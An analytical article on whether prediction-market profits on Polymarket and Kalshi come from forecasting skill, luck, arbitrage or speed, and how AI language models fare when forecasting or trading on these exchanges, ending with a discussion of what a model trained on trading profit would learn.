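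Only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed this test for skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’ on Polymarket*. That is about four times the share among all accounts, so profit does select for whatever the test measures, though less strongly than the increase suggests. Accounts that traded in many events are easier to classify as skilled, and are probably more common among top earners. Luck also raises both an account's profit and its chance of passing, so top earners would pass more often than other accounts even if nobody had any skill.

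Some of the winners classified as skilled must also have been lucky. About 5% of unskilled accounts with long records will pass the test by chance, and 3.14% of all accounts passed. The comparison isn't exact because many accounts traded in too few events to pass. With only four events, for instance, even a perfect record would occur by chance one time in 16, or 6%, which is above the 5% cutoff.

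The researchers therefore tested accounts on some events and retested them on others. Of those that passed the first test, 44% passed again. If they had only been lucky, about 5% would have. This implies that at least 41% of the accounts that passed the first test had a real advantage, and more if skilled accounts sometimes fail the retest. Nechepurenko notes that in published studies of mutual funds, about 10% of managers classified as skilled keep that classification.

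### Speed and arbitrage in the skilled group

A trader can have a real advantage without forecasting. The buyer of complete sets in the example easily passes the test, because reversing the trades would turn every guaranteed gain into a loss. Market makers would also pass, because reversing their trades would turn every spread they earned into a loss. So any market maker that the separate filter missed could be counted among the skilled winners.

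Fast traders also make money on Polymarket. *Polymarket and the House That Always Wins*, a personal blog, reports that the account 0x8dxd, which traded on Polymarket's slow crypto quotes, made $2.38 million from 33,951 trades. Another fast account made $1.72 million on $208.9 million of trading, less than a cent per dollar. This second account's profits stopped growing in mid-March 2026, probably because of Polymarket's new fees. Fees can easily remove a margin that thin, though they shouldn't make a trader worse at predicting Bitcoin.

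Nechepurenko similarly objects that basketball injury-news specialists, weather modellers, arbitrageurs and people with classified information could all count as skilled. Sports and politics each make up a little over a third of trading volume in the sample, and crypto about a fifth. Results by subject would help separate these advantages, but Gómez-Cram and colleagues have not released them.

The lucky group is also mixed. In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Three accounts had bet on his removal in the preceding days, and the test classed all three as lucky because one good bet is too little evidence of skill. The largest account's profit matches the $409,881 that prosecutors later accused a US soldier of making with classified information.

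To find such accounts, Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for ones that were opened in the week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. They found 1,950, with an average profit of $15,013, or about $29 million in total. Some may belong to newcomers who won one large bet and left, so 1,950 is not a count of insiders.

Mitts and Ofir used another screen, which flags unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets, and estimated suspicious profit at $143 million from 2023 to early 2026. But Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners. These results are compatible because the accounts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged mostly made modest sums, while the largest winners trade constantly.

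Good forecasters can also end up in the lucky group. Someone who studies a few elections each year won't reach ten events quickly, and one large stake can hide a good record on smaller ones. The 69% is therefore the share that the test can't distinguish from luck, and the share that came from luck is smaller.

### Who moves prices towards the truth

Gómez-Cram and colleagues also argue that an informed minority makes Polymarket's prices accurate. When skilled winners buy more than they sell, the price then tends to rise and the event is more likely to happen. The Jerusalem Post reports that roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement towards correct prices and tend to react first to new information.

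That fits people who understand events well, but it also fits the program that takes a stale offer a third of a second after Bitcoin moves. The program buys the side more likely to win, just before its price rises. To show that skilled traders add knowledge, the researchers would need evidence that those traders' trades still predict the outcome after the public news has had time to affect the price.

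*Whether Is Not When* comes closer to doing this, using markets that ask whether an event will happen by each of several deadlines. The paper divides each trader's profit into a part from betting on whether the event would happen and a part from betting on when. Almost no account showed real skill at betting on whether. For betting on when, 7.8% of the 13,241 accounts tested had profits that luck alone would rarely produce, and the paper estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill. The estimate is lower mainly because 5% pass such a test by chance.

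Among accounts that had traded on at least ten such events, the estimate rises to between 7.0% and 10.7%. This is probably the best evidence that some traders forecast well, since arbitrage should not usually produce profits from dates alone. But the paper finds that these traders added nothing to current prices. They also posted the order in 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts, so part of their profit may come from the bid-ask spread.

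### Ten wins from one opinion

Tests of skill also go wrong when they treat related bets as independent. Suppose someone bought Republican contracts at 50 cents in ten close races in 2024 and won them all. The chance of doing this by luck would be 1 in 1,024 if the races were unrelated, but 1 in 2 if all ten depended on the same national swing. Reversing bets event by event accounts for the link between contracts on the same race, but it still treats separate races as independent.

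Jia and Sun simulated traders to measure how much links between events affect statistical tests for skill. The false discovery rate, meaning the average share of accounts flagged as skilled that had no skill, was 0.4% to 0.6% when the tests accounted for the links and 12.5% to 39.4% when they ignored them. An analyst who ignores the links could easily be wrong about a third of the "experts" on a list, although these simulations don't show what share of Polymarket's successful accounts was lucky.

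The usual way to find "smart money", the traders' term for accounts that seem to know something, is to look for a high win rate and a profit. This method can also pick out wallets that just buy expensive contracts. A wallet that buys at 90 cents will win about 90% of the time without any skill, so a minimum win rate of 65% does little to exclude it. Of the 587 successful wallets whose price preference Jia and Sun could measure, 40% preferred to buy expensive contracts.

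### Will the winners keep winning?

If past profit came from skill, it should continue. The studies measure this in different ways:

| Study | Accounts followed | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Passed the skill test | Other events, chosen at random | 44% passed again |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Significant profits from timing | Later events | 22.5% did so again, against 9.0% of others |
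| Jia and Sun | Profitable in one week | The next week | 2.63 times the odds of a profit |
| Akey and colleagues | Monthly results | Other months | Modest persistence |

The 44% is the strongest result, but a random split doesn't test whether an advantage lasts. Suppose a fast trader made money throughout 2025 and stopped profiting when fees began in 2026. Randomly dividing the trader's 2025 events would show profits in both groups. Deciding whom to trust next month requires a test on later events.

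Jia and Sun tested later results using 1,101 wallets that they had chosen for recent profits and activity. The odds of making a profit were 2.63 times as high for wallets that had made one the week before. At that ratio, if 40% of wallets without a profit one week made one the next, about 64% of those with a profit would do so again. Inactivity can raise the ratio, because a wallet that didn't trade counts as unprofitable and inactive wallets often stay inactive. Knowing the previous week's result improved the Brier score for predicting a profit from 0.2493 to 0.2306. Without the wallets that had made exactly zero, the score improved only from 0.2480 to 0.2459, less than 1%.

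Akey and colleagues caution that the modest persistence in their monthly figures may reflect selection instead of skill. For example, losing traders may quit, so those who stay long enough to compare across months would not be typical.

### Copying successful accounts

For several days in October 2026, Jia and Sun also ran a program that copied successful wallets. When one bought a contract, the program placed a $1 order for the same contract within five minutes, paying at most 5 cents more than the original buyer. Copying is a rough test of what the winners know, because a sound opinion about an election should still be worth having two minutes later, when a speed advantage should be gone.

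The program made 20 real purchases for $20.36 and lost $3.04. In a larger simulation using live order books, 283 purchases costing $693 made $44.18. But one contract on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum made $56.07, and without it the simulation would have lost $11.89.

Late entry explains only a little of the real loss. The program paid an average of 0.6 cents more per contract than the wallets it copied, which adds up to roughly 20 cents across the 20 trades. Fees may have added another 40 cents, if the ten trades listed in the paper are typical. Most of the loss therefore came from copied bets that did badly, although 20 bets are too few to show whether the wallets' owners were bad forecasters or had a poor week.

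The ten wallets in that list show how much a wallet's record depends on the period measured. Four had lost money over their whole history in the subject where the program copied them. One had made about $35,000 on football contracts over the past month but had lost $2.16 million on them since it started.

### Bots with coin-flip accuracy

Journalists and researchers have also tried to measure how much money goes to automated traders. Silverman and colleagues, writing for Bloomberg, looked at about two million wallets active since the start of 2025. They counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total, a rule from Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego.

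By that rule, bots made $131 million as a group and everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000, and most bots lost money.

The rule is crude, because a person could reach 1,000 trades by making about two a day over the 16 months, while a program that made ten trades a day for two months would count as human. Still, the typical bot made 89 trades per active day and the typical non-bot made 2.2, so most accounts are probably classified correctly.

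Briefs' *Most Polymarket Traders Are Losing Money. Bots Are Cleaning Up* (2026) reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts are bots, but this figure is harder to assess because Briefs gives no method for identifying them. Automation also doesn't show why an account profits, since a bot could be running an excellent election model.

Della Vedova attributes the difference between bots' profits and retail traders' losses to execution, meaning the price a trader gets, rather than to forecasting. In the 222 million trades his paper covers, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while bots picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes the results.

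Win rates alone can't show that a trader profits without forecasting skill. A trader who pays 47 cents per contract on average and wins 49.9% of the time makes 2.9 cents per contract, and may be an excellent forecaster. Della Vedova's stronger evidence is that no type of trader was more accurate than prices implied, though an average for all bots could hide a few that were.

The split between forecasting and execution profit also depends on which price the analyst treats as fair. Suppose a trader buys YES at 58 cents when the midpoint is 60, and the contract pays $1. If the midpoint is the fair price, 40 cents of the 42-cent profit come from choosing the right side and 2 cents from buying below the midpoint. If the analyst instead uses the average price over the market's life, say 75 cents, the split is 25 and 17. Della Vedova warns that such averages give misleading results.

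According to Quantpedia, about 70% of the bots' advantage came from entering early. The bots bought more than eight days before settlement on average, while casual traders bought about three days before. But buying early isn't profitable in itself. If prices are accurate, a contract bought at 50 cents wins half the time and one bought at 85 cents wins 85% of the time, so both buyers break even on average before costs.

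Early buyers profit only if their contracts are worth more than they paid. They may have traded against people who overpaid for the other side, or earned the spread by waiting for others to accept their price, but they may also have forecast the outcome. Some of what Della Vedova counts as execution could therefore be forecasting. His results still show that how often an account is right is a poor guide to whether it makes money.

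### Active traders in one election

Kalshi doesn't publish each account's trades, but *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses user-level records of Kalshi's 2024 election trading. The paper groups traders by how active they were and finds that returns differed between the groups.

This difference is weak evidence that one group knew more than the other, because it comes from a single election. People who traded only once put 73% of their money in the main contract on Kamala Harris, who lost. The side that traders chose explains about half of the difference between the groups. If Harris had won, the same casual traders would have had much better results with the same knowledge.

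Early results also partly determine who becomes an active trader. Someone whose first bet loses value may stop, while someone whose bet gains has more money to continue. The authors claim only that active traders were less likely to bet in line with their own politics, not that they were more skilled.

The paper also divides profit by the dollars traded, which brings frequent traders' returns closer to zero. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sells them at 51 makes $10 on $1,010 of trading, or about 1%. After doing this a hundred times, the trader has turned $500 into $1,500, but the return by this measure is still about 1%.

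### How much comes from forecasting

No study divides all of Polymarket's profit into forecasting and everything else. This is how far each one gets:

| Study | Forecasting | Other strategies | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Cram and colleagues | Some part of 31% | The rest of that 31%, including market making | 69% |
| Akey and colleagues | No share given | No share given, though winners mostly post limit orders | All of it |
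| Jia and Sun | None | None | All of it |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Real skill in timing for 1.4–3.8% of tested accounts, but no share of profit | None | Nearly all of it |
| Della Vedova | None for any group as a whole | The bots' $133 million, which he attributes to execution | Some early entry may be forecasting |
| *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* | None | None | All of it |

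The first row gives the best available answer. Forecasting explains less than 31% of the gains that researchers can attribute to anything but luck, because that 31% must also cover market makers, fast traders and arbitrageurs. The true share could be higher if many good forecasters are among the winners classed as lucky, or it could be only a few percent. A top earner picked at random has about a one-in-eight chance of passing the skill test, and a smaller chance of being a proven forecaster.

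Adding up the profits of each strategy from separate studies and subtracting them from the total wouldn't give a better estimate, because the same dollar can appear in several studies. A program that makes markets in five-minute Bitcoin contracts may count as a bot for Della Vedova, a market maker for Gómez-Cram and colleagues, and one of the top 1% for Akey and colleagues. The $131 million and $133 million are also estimates of nearly the same thing, so adding them would double-count.

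The totals also differ in whose losses are subtracted, which matters because traders' gains and losses cancel out before fees and rewards. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket’s Loss Statistics Hide a Different Reality* reports $3.7 billion in realized profits for fewer than 0.04% of addresses. That is 28 times the $131 million for bots, mainly because it counts only big winners, while the bot total is net of unsuccessful bots' losses.

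This problem gets worse when one person places opposite bets from different accounts, because a total of all winning accounts includes the gain but not the matching loss. Akey and colleagues look for wash trading in their data but do not remove it from their basic profit figures.

Even a single account's measured profit can depend on which trades the records include. Allium's *User PnL*, the guide to a commercial dataset, warns that some market makers appear to have lost money because the records count only trades from orders they posted. If a maker buys through a posted order and later sells by accepting someone else's bid, the records include the purchase but not the sale. Allium flags such losses as suspect, and an analyst who ignored the flags would rank some of the most successful market makers among the losers.

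## AI forecasters that beat the market price and still lose money

Polymarket's records include each account's trades but not its owner's probability estimates. Researchers can ask an AI model for its estimate, then calculate what it would have earned by betting on that estimate. On Prophet Arena, a benchmark that does this with live questions from Kalshi, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly better than the market price but would still have lost about 6 cents per dollar bet.

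### A good score and 94 cents on the dollar

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, evaluated 23 language models on 1,367 events that settled before October 11, 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and market prices, and gave a probability for each contract. The benchmark then placed a simulated $1 bet on each contract, on whichever side the model's forecast made better value. These are the results for the five models the paper highlights:

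| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |

Only GPT-5 beat the price, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. Confirming a lead that small would take about 15,000 independent questions if the forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points, according to a formula from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov. GPT-5's loss is better established, because the 95% confidence interval for its return runs from about 90 to 98.5 cents on the dollar.

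The models also saw the market price before they answered, so they could have copied it. Some did better than the price on forecasts made long before settlement. In the last few hours, the market did better because traders picked up breaking news faster. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts from the final three hours.

Newer models have since joined Prophet Arena. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* reports that the company's own model, Foresight V3, ranks first on the live leaderboard, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The claim is undated, and a high rank on the leaderboard does not imply a profit.

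### How equal bets waste a good forecast

A bettor who repeated the market's probabilities would have got back 90 cents per dollar, so most of GPT-5's loss may have little to do with its forecasts. The betting rule is a likely cause. A dollar buys far more contracts at 2 cents than at 50, so small errors about longshots can cost more than the model gains from being right about bigger questions.

Suppose a model forecasts two events. It is exactly right about the first and slightly too high on the second.

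| | First event | Second event | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 50% | 2% | |
| Model's forecast | 70% | 3% | |
| True chance | 70% | 1% | |
| Model's average Brier advantage | +0.0400 | −0.0003 | Better than the market |
| Average profit, $1 on each | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Average profit, same $2, contracts in proportion to the disagreement | +$0.80 | Less than −$0.01 | +$0.80 |

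The last two rows use the same forecasts. The second rule makes money because it puts almost all of the $2 on the event where the model disagrees most with the market.

Equal-sized bets can also make a model look more skilled than it is. In an example from the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Even if the market price had been right, the same bet would have won 11% of the time.

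### Splitting the profit into three parts

In July 2026, a group of researchers, one of whom works at Kalshi, published an explanation of how accuracy turns into profit. They use a rule like the one in the table's last row. The trader buys YES if the forecast is above the price and NO if it is below, and the number of contracts is proportional to the difference. Under this rule,

expected profit = score advantage over the price + a term for distance from the price − the cost of moving the price

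With the Brier score, the distance term is the square of the difference between forecast and price. If *p* is the forecast, *q* the price and *x* the outcome (1 or 0), a trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts at price *q* makes

2(*p* − *q*)(*x* − *q*) = [(*q* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²

The term in square brackets is the market's Brier score minus the trader's. Multiplying out both sides shows that they are equal for every outcome, and therefore on average.

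Suppose a trader forecasts 0.9 when the price is 0.5 and the true chance is 0.6. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, so the forecast has the worse average Brier score, 0.33 against 0.25. With the bet scaled up by 100 for round numbers, the trader buys 80 YES contracts for $40. They pay $48 on average, for a profit of $8. In the formula, the worse score subtracts $8 and the distance term adds $16.

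The last term is what the trader loses by using up the cheapest offers. If only 40 contracts are on sale at 50 cents and the next 40 cost 54 cents, the average profit falls to $6.40. Kalshi's taker fee, at the 0.07 rate, reduces it by another $1.40.

A trader needs more than strong disagreement with the market to profit under the formula. When the price of 50% is correct, someone who says 90% or 10% at random gains 0.16 from distance and loses 0.16 on the score, and so breaks even. The trader in the example profits because the event was more likely than the price implied. The forecast was in the right direction but far too confident, and the Brier score penalizes that overconfidence while this betting rule does not.

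The formula also shows how a forecaster can beat the price, size every bet sensibly and still lose money. If the price is 50% and the model correctly forecasts 52%, it buys four contracts under the same rule and makes 8 cents on average before costs. The fee is 7 cents, and an ask one cent above the midpoint adds another 4 cents, so the trade loses 3 cents on average.

### Newer models on archived questions

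The researchers tested the rule on 94,453 archived forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events, covering 18 combinations of model and prompt. Five of the 18 had a better Brier score than the price, and all five made a simulated profit. Here is a selection, with the results of equal-sized bets for comparison:

| Model | Brier advantage over the price | Return, proportional bets | 95% confidence interval | Return, equal bets |
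|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +27.4% to +50.9% | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +16.7% to +42.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +14.4% to +41.4% | +4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +2.3% to +33.3% | +3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.0203 | −0.2% | −7.8% to +7.3% | −2.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −6.8% | −13.2% to −0.1% | −3.5% |

The 2025 loss on Prophet Arena is no longer typical of the best models, at least in simulation. The rule helped the accurate models most and did little for the weak ones.

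Like the hypothetical 0.9 forecast, GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market but made a profit. This example is shaky, though, because the same model returned 7.3% and −0.2% with two other prompts, and the confidence intervals for both include zero.

All these returns are calculated on the assumption that every order fills at the recorded price without moving it. This assumption is reasonable when trading a few dollars, but much less so for a large account.

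The researchers also tried the Kelly criterion, which stakes the share of a trader's money that would make it grow fastest if the forecasts were correct. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost everything under this rule, while GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its money more than thirteen times. However, the paper's formula seems to be wrong for NO bets. If the price is 90% and the forecast is 60%, it stakes three times the trader's money instead of the correct one third. The test therefore shows what happens to a trader who borrows heavily, and provides little evidence about correct Kelly betting.

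### A $200 trial on Kalshi

The same researchers let Google's Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. Every two hours, a program got new probabilities from the model and moved its holdings towards the size set by the rule. It filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80.3%.

Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. If both percentages refer to the original $200, those six trades produced about $112 of the $161 profit. The researchers say the trial is too small to establish a reliable advantage. Its orders averaged 11 contracts, so it also doesn't show whether the method would work with more money. Kalshi has an interest in showing that good forecasters can profit on its exchange, which is another reason to repeat the trial independently.

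Some choices about what to trade could also have affected the result. The researchers decided in advance that the program would avoid markets on what public figures would say, because language models had done badly on them in earlier data, and would stop trading three hours before an event was due to be decided. They also dropped a market on the month's top AI model because its rules did not specify which ranking would decide it. That exclusion would matter if they made it after seeing how the trade turned out.

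The formula attributes about nine-tenths of the return to better scores and the rest to distance. In one trade where Gemini scored better than the market, Kalshi's price implied a 66% chance that the US president would sign an executive order between April 19 and 25. Gemini cut its estimate to 31% because the order in the news was dated April 18, one day too early to count. The president signed none that week, and the program made $19.23.

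In another live run, in late March, Gemini paid 12 cents each for contracts that the US oil reserve would stay above 415 million barrels. The government had already announced a large release of oil, but the official count was at 7 a.m. on a Friday, before the first deliveries could affect it. Gemini sold a day later at 87 cents and made $45.65 on the market after subtracting losses from earlier trades there. The trade required only working out what public documents already implied and most traders had overlooked, which is on the border between forecasting and careful reading of the rules.

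### Six models with $10,000 each

The largest real-money test went much worse, with all six models losing money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model $10,000 to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models searched the web, kept notes and chose their own trades every 15 to 45 minutes.

| Model | Trades | Return | Settled positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|
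| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the accuracy of their first predictions rather than luck, but they give no confidence intervals. The 2,916 trades are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent bets would be. Weather contracts made up 71–97% of each model's settled positions, and several bets on the same cold spell can win or lose together. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on February 6, but five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related positions settled against it.

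Zhang and colleagues did not score the models' probabilities, so we can't tell from the test whether the models forecast well but traded badly. Trading costs must explain part of the losses. The models always accepted standing offers, and they closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so they paid trading costs on both the purchase and the sale of those positions. On a 50-cent contract with a 4-cent spread, buying and immediately selling costs about 7.5 cents including Kalshi's fees, or 15% of the stake.

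From February 9, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. They lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks. One of the six made no trades and the other five made 481 in total, so the smaller loss may partly reflect less betting. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions there, the highest rate in the study, but still lost 1.85%.

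Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The accounts lost 24% over the full eight weeks, so nearly all of the loss would have had to come after February 9. Yet Grok 4.1 Fast's account had already fallen sharply twice by February 5.

Four newer models traded with simulated money for the last three days. Their Polymarket results ranged from a 6% gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a 10% loss for Claude Opus 4.6, but three days are too few to rank them.

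### Taking the bets out of the model's hands

One response to these losses is to let the model forecast and have ordinary software decide what to trade. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called Raven-Agent that works this way. It ranks possible trades by expected return per month, so a small gain next week can rank above a larger one next year. It keeps the top four and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on each. Fixed rules that the model cannot override cap the size of each trade and the total at risk, close positions that have lost too much, and stop new trades after a large overall loss.

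Wang and colleagues replayed archived Polymarket forecasts under five rules:

| Rule | Trades | Total stake | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent bargain | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stake proportional to the disagreement | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10, only if the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's checks, $10 per trade | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
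| Raven-Agent's checks and bet sizes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

Proportional stakes were the worst choice here, although a similar rule did best with the stronger models on archived questions. The rules differ slightly because Wang and colleagues made the dollars staked, rather than the number of contracts, proportional to the disagreement, which puts more weight on cheap contracts. The bigger difference is probably the quality of the forecasts. The forecasts here had an average Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by saying 50% every time. Betting more where the model disagrees most with the market is a bad idea if the model is most often wrong in those cases.

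Raven-Agent's $131 profit is weak evidence that its rules fix the problem. The last two rows contain the same 42 trades, so a few large stakes on winning trades could account for the whole improvement. Some positions also had not settled when the researchers valued them. In live trading, the system had made $53.92 from 20 predictions, with $251 still in open positions.

The separation is still an attractive way to limit losses. Zhang and colleagues' software enforced a cap of 15% of an account in any one market, regardless of how much the model tried to bet. Wang and colleagues argue that models often ignored the softer advice about risk in their instructions. They also cite PolyBench, another test on Polymarket data, in which most models lost money under realistic trading conditions.

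### Scoring the forecast instead

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring agents' probabilities instead of having them trade. In their benchmark, Foresight Arena, agents submit sealed forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so that none can copy another.

The 0.9 example shows one advantage of this approach. Someone deciding whether to insure against an event needs to know that its chance is 60%, and a model's forecast of 90% would mislead them even though the model made money. Scoring can also show why an agent beats the market. Its probabilities may match how often events happen, or it may be better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's method measures the two separately.

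Scoring removes the effect of fees, spreads and arbitrary bet sizes, but it does not reduce the effect of luck. For one question, the score advantage equals the profit from a proportional bet minus the squared distance between forecast and price. That distance is fixed before the event, so the outcome changes both measures by the same amount.

Foresight Arena's published leaderboard doesn't yet show which approach is more useful. It lists real models by name, but its numbers come from simulated agents. After 350 simulated questions, the best agent led the market by 0.005, which was not statistically significant.

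Zhang and colleagues argue that profit is the harder test because a model earns it only where the crowd is wrong. They say that buying at 20 cents and being right shows a real edge, while buying at 99 cents shows almost nothing. That is true of a long series of 20-cent bets, but a trader with no edge would still win a single one a fifth of the time. They also assume that the model made its money by disagreeing with the crowd about the event, but a trader can profit without disagreeing by taking stale quotes or buying complete sets.

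### Little sign of arbitrage or speed

There is very little evidence so far that language models earn money through arbitrage, speed or market making. Many profitable accounts on Polymarket are automated, but researchers can't tell from trading records what software an account uses, and a program that copies Binance's price needs no language model. Lejmi trained AI market makers that were not language models on Polymarket order books, and they showed no average profit on new markets.

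Researchers have used language models to match questions across exchanges and to find logically linked contracts. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a system for replaying past markets to test trading agents, mentions earlier work that grouped related questions to find trading signals. These are steps towards arbitrage, which also requires placing the orders.

In the archived forecasts, Gemini 3 flagged an inconsistency that looked like an arbitrage opportunity. The market gave a higher chance to more than three inches of rain in Dallas than to more than two, even though any total above three inches is also above two. An arbitrageur would have tried to buy YES on two inches and NO on three. The benchmark required only probabilities from Gemini, which treated the prices as unreliable and forecast a 22% chance of more than two inches, against a market price of 98%. The simulated bet on NO cost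 5 cents per contract and paid a dollar.

The live tests gave models little chance to do anything else. In Prediction Arena, they could not post standing offers, and the prices they saw could be out of date by the time they acted. Their instructions suggested "market-making", but used the word to mean buying a contract and selling it after the price moved. Gemini's $200 trial ran on a two-hour cycle and avoided the hours before settlement, when speed counts most. A model with a fast data feed and permission to post its own orders might trade very differently, but none of these tests included one.

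## What a model trained on profit would learn

The models in those tests had finished training before they began to trade, so their gains and losses did not change how they traded afterwards. A model trained on profit would become more likely to repeat whatever had made money, whether or not it involved a forecast. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on its profits from Kalshi or Polymarket, so what such a model would learn must be inferred from the arithmetic of the reward and from similar experiments.

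### From profit to habit

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose YES and NO each cost 50 cents on a question where the true chance is 53%. The model can also buy complete sets on another event for 99 cents each, including fees. Four attempts might go like this:

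| Attempt | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10 YES | +$5.00 | −$5.00 | +$0.30 |
| Buy 10 NO | −$5.00 | +$5.00 | −$0.30 |
| Buy 10 complete sets on the other event | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the event happens, training pushes the model hard towards buying YES. If it doesn't, as happens 47% of the time, training pushes the model just as hard towards NO, the worse bet. In both cases, training gives the model a small push in the right direction on complete sets.

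Buying YES has the highest average profit, so training should eventually favour it. But the 30 cents is small compared with the $5 swings, so this may take a very large number of questions.

### Sixteen trades or 1,100

A rough guide is how many trades it takes before a strategy's average profit is twice its standard error, which is the typical error in an average. For *n* independent trades, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so

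*n* = (2 × standard deviation / average profit)²

A 50-cent contract that pays $1 and has a 53% chance of winning earns 3 cents on average. The standard deviation of its profit is √(0.53 × 0.47) dollars, or about 50 cents, so it takes about 1,100 independent trades (*n*) for the expected average profit to be two standard errors above zero.

Now take an arbitrage that earns 1 cent per contract 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the second order does not fill and the trader loses 10 cents getting rid of the first contract. The average profit is only 0.78 cents, but the standard deviation is 1.54 cents, so *n* is about 16.

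The same formula gives these figures for other strategies:

| Strategy | Average profit per contract | Standard deviation | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage that fails 2% of the time | 0.78 cents | 1.5 cents | 16 |
| Stale Bitcoin quote worth 69 cents, bought for 52.75 including the fee | 16.4 cents | 46 cents | 32 |
| Forecasting edge of 10 cents at a price of 50 | 10 cents | 49 cents | 96 |
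| Buying every NO at 50 cents when YES is overpriced by 4.5 cents | 4.5 cents | 50 cents | 490 |
| Forecasting edge of 3 cents at a price of 50 | 3 cents | 50 cents | 1,100 |

These numbers apply only if trades are independent and equal in size, the edge is constant, each trade receives its own reward, and the model already makes the trade in question. Training starts to change the model before profits reach the two-standard-error threshold, so the last column shows only roughly when the signal starts to outweigh luck.

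The figure of 16 trades is less reliable than it looks, because in 72% of runs of 16 trades no arbitrage fails. Early training would therefore usually reward this strategy as if it were riskless. That does little harm here, but a losing strategy can look equally safe. A model that buys 98-cent contracts with a 97% chance of winning loses money on average, but it has a 61% chance of winning all of its first 16 trades.

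### When forecasting comes first

Competition can reverse the ranking, because the arbitrage fails when a faster trader takes the second contract. At a failure rate of 5%, the arbitrage takes about 114 trades to reach two standard errors. At 7.5%, it takes about 1,100, the same as the 3-cent forecasting edge, and above 9.1% it loses money.

A shortage of contracts makes the arbitrage harder to detect when the reward also includes profit from other bets. If each trade has its own reward, trading fewer contracts reduces the profit and the noise together, so detecting the arbitrage still takes 16 trades. But suppose the reward is the profit from a whole trading session, in which the model also bets on 100 contracts at 50 cents. The bet adds noise of about $50, while an arbitrage limited to 15 contracts adds an average profit of 12 cents. Detecting the arbitrage would then take more than 700,000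 sessions, while detecting an edge of 3 cents per contract in the bet would still take only about 1,100.

The model also has to try a strategy before training can reinforce it. If it attempts an arbitrage once in 1,000 sessions, it needs 16,000 sessions to make 16 trades. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found this limit in small language models trained on profit in simulated markets. A price war would have paid off against a rival that kept undercutting, but the models rarely started one and never learned to. When the researchers forced price wars into training, the models learned them, but mostly only for the situations where they had been forced.

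The standard version of GRPO divides each attempt's result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which favours arbitrage. If three attempts do nothing and the fourth makes 10 cents, the fourth is reinforced as strongly as if it had made $50.

### What the model is allowed to do

The strategies a model can discover depend on the actions available in training.

| Training environment | Ways to profit without forecasting | Main drawback |
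|---|---|---|
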